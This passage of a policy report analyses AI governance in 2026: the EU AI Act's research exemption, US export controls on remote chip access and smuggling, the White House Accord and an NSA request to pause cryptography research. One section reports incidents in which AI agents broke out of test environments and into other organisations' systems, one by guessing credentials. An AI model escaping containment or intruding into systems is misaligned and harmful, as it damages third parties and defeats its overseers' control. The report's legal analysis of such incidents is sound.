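In July 2026 the Commission announced letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the future consortia obtain chips, and described the letters as part of the trade deal. The gigafactory rules restrict the involvement of companies from outside the participating countries if it would harm the EU's strategic interests or security. The EU is therefore more selective about who owns the centres than about who makes the hardware.

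This makes some sense, because the two kinds of dependence carry different risks. A foreign cloud provider can cut off a customer in a day, and its home government may be able to demand the customer's data. A foreign chip maker can refuse the next order, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. Gigafactories under European control would reduce the risks of relying on foreign clouds but not the risk of a refused chip order, which would return every five years or so as the chips wear out or become outdated.

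*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, advises the EU against copying the American or Chinese model. It recommends combining moderate regulation with competition policy and working with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, because Europe gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from treating it as a contest between powers. Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with European cloud providers, supported the project, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. If the paper is right, cheap access to computing matters more for Europe than owning the largest centres.

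Dependence on American chips could also make the AI Act harder to enforce, because its most demanding duties fall mainly on American developers. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for online platforms, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The US could also apply pressure by withholding chips. There is no public sign that Washington has linked chip supplies to the AI Act, or that the Commission has softened a decision for fear that it might.

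### What the research exemption covers

The Omnibus also left unchanged the AI Act's research exemption, which consists of two exclusions in Article 2. Under paragraph 6, the act does not cover AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under paragraph 8, it does not cover research, testing or development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing "in real world conditions".

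| Situation | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| A university trains a model and uses it only for its own research | No (paragraph 6) |
| The university puts the model online for anyone to download | Possibly, because releasing it can count as placing it on the market |
| A company tests an unreleased model in a closed environment | Probably not (paragraph 8) |
| The company's staff use the unreleased model in their daily work | Lawyers disagree |
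| The company tests a model it already sells in the EU | The timing exclusion no longer fits |

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the exemption may not cover researchers who publish code or models with their papers, as is normal in machine learning, and that they may lack the time, money or expertise to comply with the act. American export law instead encourages publication, because research intended for publication is exempt from the rules on sharing technology with foreigners. A team with partners in Boston and Paris could therefore gain an exemption under American law and lose one under EU law by deciding to publish.

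A company benefits more from the exemption if it keeps its strongest model to itself, even though that model may be the most dangerous. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, because "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. The act might even apply to a system in California if staff in Europe use its output. However, a recital, an explanatory note in the act's preamble, suggests that the duties on models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do.

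### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 incidents involving AI agents tested these clauses. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune (2026)). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares (2026)) reports Google's statement in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

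Paragraph 8 seems to fit such cases closely, since the agents were under evaluation when they escaped. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the act's reporting duty for that reason. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. Although the agents acted in the real world, the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned experiment better than an escape.

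Two arguments support the Commission. The Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risks covers those that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and it would have little effect if it excluded everything done before the sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer does with a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models in the EU. If an escaped agent ran on a later version of one of those models, its developer could hardly call the work pre-market research. The exclusion would apply much more clearly if the agent ran on an entirely new model.

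The answer may therefore depend on which duty is at issue and on how each company built the model it was testing, which outsiders mostly cannot tell. A company could have no duty to report an escape and still have failed to assess the risks of its development work. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts had doubted in October that the act extended that far.

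There is a reasonable policy argument for the exemption even here. The act requires developers to attack their own models in tests, and if every failed test could lead to a fine, some would run milder tests or hold them outside the EU. But a regulator can punish weak containment without punishing the test, just as a laboratory may study dangerous viruses but must keep them inside the building. Paragraph 8 preserves part of this distinction by requiring research to comply with other EU law, though little other law deals with containing AI agents.

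The Commission was already in informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the Commission had called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that escape human control.

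Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission can therefore learn a good deal about how the companies contain their models before anyone settles whether the exemption covers the incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By 6 December 2026 it had announced no formal investigation. If it opens one and fines either company, an appeal would probably give the EU's courts their first chance to decide what the research exemption covers.

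## September to December 2026: new US chip controls, voluntary safety commitments and limits on research

While the European Commission was sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, the US government mostly asked AI developers for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 leading companies signed safety commitments with President Trump. The binding US rules that autumn concerned chips. On 19 November BIS extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and required licences for chip exports to five more countries. About two weeks later, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research.

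### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent remote access to one in Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that the export rules do not cover supplying computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of the calculation. BIS asked the industry about this gap in October 2023 but left it open for three more years.

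The House had already voted 369 to 22 on 13 January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled chips. Gear Live reports that the Senate had not voted on the bill by the summer, and doubts that BIS can regulate remote access under existing law.

BIS avoided part of that objection by applying the November rule's main control to the hardware, although some news reports describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Whether a chip needs a licence now depends on who will use the data centre it goes to. The objection is stronger for chips that an operator already owns, because BIS requires a licence if the operator later starts to serve Chinese customers on a large scale, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster also calls several of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres contestable.

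### A limit of about 760 chips

In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, the agency requires a licence when a seller knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which in practice mostly means China. Computing power is significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. For the H100, that is

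12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The H200 has the same TPP, so the number is the same. For the newer B200 it is about 330.

The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a leading model. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is less than half the 1,700 chips a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let any company buy without a licence. It is also tiny compared with the size of the industry, since 760 H100s draw only about half a megawatt.

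BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid needing a licence by splitting chips between them. An operator that rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at each of two linked sites supplies 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence. If the sites are not linked, each supplies 7.9 million TPP and the operator does not need one.

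This makes sense if the aim is to prevent training, because thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange data constantly. It does less to stop a Chinese company from answering users' questions on small groups of chips in many unconnected places. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and serving users from abroad. If so, the rule pushes training into China, and training is the work that Chinese chips do worst. That would raise demand there for both Huawei's chips and the H200s that Washington has licensed, and Beijing's import permits would determine which gained more.

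BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. A company such as ByteDance needs both exempt and non-exempt computing, and the same chip can do either. BIS therefore depends on operators to report honestly what their customers are running.

These invented cases, all with H100s, show how the parts of the rule fit together.

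| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A French operator rents 700 chips at one site to a Chinese AI developer | No (11.1 million TPP) |
| It rents the same customer 100 more at a linked site | Yes (12.6 million TPP) |
| A Chinese online shop rents 2,000 chips in Japan to recommend products | No, if the operator meets the reporting and checking conditions |
| A Malaysian company imports 5,000 chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
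| An American company sends 5,000 chips to its own data centre in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports them |
| That data centre later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |

A large gap remains because export rules apply to goods that leave the United States or move between or within other countries, and chips installed in a data centre in Texas do neither. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Officials would have learned about some of this use through Biden's proposed reporting rule for American cloud companies, but the government never completed it.

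### Ninety days, and no warning

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. The agency relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are due on 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut the service. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions". The threat to their next shipment of chips is serious for an operator that has to replace its hardware every few years but weaker for one that plans to close. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not published how many it expects.

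In the same month, ten days before the new rule took effect, BIS loosened another control by extending the suspension of its 2025 restrictions on companies at least half owned by listed Chinese organisations until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had criticised "mixed signals", because the government was licensing H200 sales to China while Congress was trying to restrict remote access. By November the executive branch was both licensing sales and restricting remote access, so a Chinese company with an American licence for thousands of H200s could still need another licence to rent 800 of the same chips in Johor.

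### Five countries and the evidence of smuggling

BIS used a separate requirement against smuggling, which, unlike renting, was always a crime. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up in China. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries under a licence requirement to have advanced chips made by foreign factories such as TSMC's. The factory must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip, and the designer now has fewer ways to show otherwise.

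SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is about a million chips, more than the 879,000 that BIS licensed for sale to China. The firm keeps its full data private, but Nanos and colleagues present some of the public evidence. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China classifies imports by where they were made and Taiwan classifies exports by where it sends them, so the gap suggests that most of these servers pass through other countries.

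That alone does not prove smuggling, because ordinary servers are legal to sell and fall into the same customs category. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each in 2026, about the price of a server full of AI chips. Some could be licensed H200 servers, since eight H200 chips cost about 216,000 dollars at the reported price, without the rest of the server. Large-scale diversion is likely given these figures, but they are not enough to confirm the total of 1.5 gigawatts.

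The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. House Democrats have asked Commerce for records to find out whether anyone halted the inquiry.

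### What has stalled

Chosun Biz, a Korean newspaper, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. They also write that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have suspended loans.

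Estimates of the money involved are rough. Nanos and colleagues use public trade statistics to estimate 11 billion dollars or more in 2026, which seems to measure the trade now at risk rather than cancelled contracts. AIAIAI.FYI attributes a figure of 12.58 billion dollars to SemiAnalysis for cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule. That is about a seventh of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in one quarter of 2026, and it combines cancelled projects with delayed ones that may resume in the spring. SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg headline of 25 November that gives the same order of magnitude.

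The rule is probably not the only reason funding stopped. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before BIS released the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. He was back by early December. A bank that stopped lending to a Johor project that month may have feared the licence requirement, the criminal case, or both. Funding stopped before BIS had time to refuse many licences, so the effect so far has come mainly through expectations.

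Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a Johor property consultant who says investors have become more selective but have not fled. An anonymous former manager of a data-centre project in Malaysia is more pessimistic and thinks that up to half the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia may never be built. The manager says operators reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, expecting Chinese clients to use half of it. This is only one person's opinion, but it shows why announced capacity was a poor guide to real demand even before the rule.

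### How the governments responded

Malaysia had the most to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly 30 billion US dollars). Yet its government sided with Washington almost at once, saying on 18 November that data centres must comply with the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them listed under Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host or serve any of the seven.

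Its investment figures help explain this. American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment in those nine months, and Chinese companies for about 38 billion. BIS had also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export rules. According to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a country that lets chips through risks losing American technology altogether, which would also deter other investors.

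Singapore was already cooperating. Its police joined American agents in an on-site check of Megaspeed in June 2025, and its own investigation continues. Less is known about how Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil responded. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

The governments that comply cannot be sure that this will be enough. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that members of Congress want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. The Malaysian company discussed under the Diffusion Rule has already had four legal positions in under two years and could face a fifth.

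### Selling American AI to the same countries

The United States also promotes AI sales abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign countries complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The packages the government selects can receive federal loans and guarantees. They must comply with the export controls, so companies cannot use the programme to sell what BIS restricts.

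The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated the sales goal when it announced the rule, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate purposes. But buyers in Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, the sort of growing markets such a programme would be meant for, now have to wait for a licence.

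The rule tries to serve both goals through its exclusion for American-owned operators. An American cloud company can build in Thailand without a licence for each order, and it answers to American courts if the chips disappear. The exclusion therefore has a security rationale, but it also protects the American cloud industry, because a Thai competitor needs a licence for the same chips and is delayed while it waits. The arrangement does least for a Thai government that wants computing power under Thai ownership, which is also the customer most likely to consider buying from Huawei.

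Trump then contradicted both policies. On 20 November he told reporters that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them, and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. The published rule contains no such ban, and the exclusion for American operators presupposes that they can build abroad. A company deciding whether to join the export programme still has to weigh what the president said against what BIS published the day before.

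In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written for SemiAnalysis before the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. The November rule is better designed than its critics might have feared, since it targets large-scale training for Chinese companies and, outside the five countries, leaves most other customers alone. Its weak point is the five-country requirement, which burdens every local buyer to catch a minority.

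### The White House Accord

The administration addressed the safety of AI models themselves through voluntary commitments, not law. Companies signed the commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here means AI.

The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027.

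The order of those dates is a problem because the companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the audits should measure. Matt Schruers of the industry group CCIA had made the same point about audits in Congress's bills, saying that lawmakers first need to decide on a standard. NIST's testing centre would be a natural choice to write the standard, but it is small and had no permanent director in November.

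In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and security from a group that included most of the same companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average was just over half of the possible points, and scores were lowest on protecting model weights from theft. A low score may partly reflect secrecy, since a company can protect its weights well and publish nothing about it. Audits could help with this problem if the auditors report to someone other than the company.

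### Who coordinates and who can enforce

The president's statements on AI varied that autumn. In mid-September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and two weeks later he signed the Accord. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as the United States stayed ahead of China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". BIS's 132-page chip rule took effect the same day.

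The administration's policies can be read as consistent. It uses law to decide who may have American AI and relies on voluntary commitments for how American companies build it, and the two approaches serve different goals. But this leaves safety with the weaker tools, although the year's most alarming incidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, came from American companies and would have happened under any export control.

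| Policy | Who leads it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it; BIS runs it | Fines, prison and the loss of future chips |
| AI export programme | Commerce, with the State Department on financing | Loss of federal support |
| White House Accord | Task force under the director of national intelligence | Bad publicity |
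| Pause in cryptography research | NSA | No known penalty |

Coherence, in Rogge and Reichardt's sense, is poor in both halves. BIS announced that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The National Security Council's job is to coordinate departments, so its involvement could be a sign of better coordination. But BIS still has to interpret the rule, judge applications and investigate violations, and exporters with questions will be asking officials who did not draft the text. BIS had already needed more than a year to explain what remained of the Diffusion Rule.

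The Accord has the opposite weakness. Its coordinator is clearly the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies but cannot regulate private companies. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and investors could sue a listed company that misled them about its audits. Both routes are slow and uncertain, and the commission has spent 2026 arguing that consumer law limits what states may demand of AI companies. California's and New York's laws, which Trump wants to displace, therefore remain the main enforceable safety duties on these developers in the United States.

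### A request to stop looking for weak codes

Cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. AI models have become good at mathematics, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found new weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

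On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had limited access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA's worry is understandable, because replacing a widely used encryption method takes years. Such a method is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and factory equipment, and a published attack would work on all of them until the method is replaced. But a flaw that stays secret can also help the agency read foreign communications, so outsiders cannot tell whether its request is meant to protect these systems or to help it gather intelligence.

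Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The benefit of a pause depends on how soon others could find the same flaws. In November a group of senators cited estimates that leading Chinese AI trails American AI by six to nine months. If the same lag holds for codebreaking, which nobody outside government can check, a pause beginning in December would keep the flaws secret until about the following summer. That could be worthwhile if engineers used the time to repair the most exposed systems. But engineers need to be told what to repair, so a pause that also kept the findings within one small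 team would delay the repairs as well as the attacks.

The request also fits badly with American rules on research. Reagan's 1985 directive gives two options, classifying research or leaving it unrestricted, and an informal request to pause is neither. If the companies agreed to keep their results secret for security reasons, they could also lose the export rules' exclusion for fundamental research. Technology for breaking encryption is on the control list, so they might then need licences to share it with foreign colleagues in their own offices, which could exclude some of the people best able to do the work.
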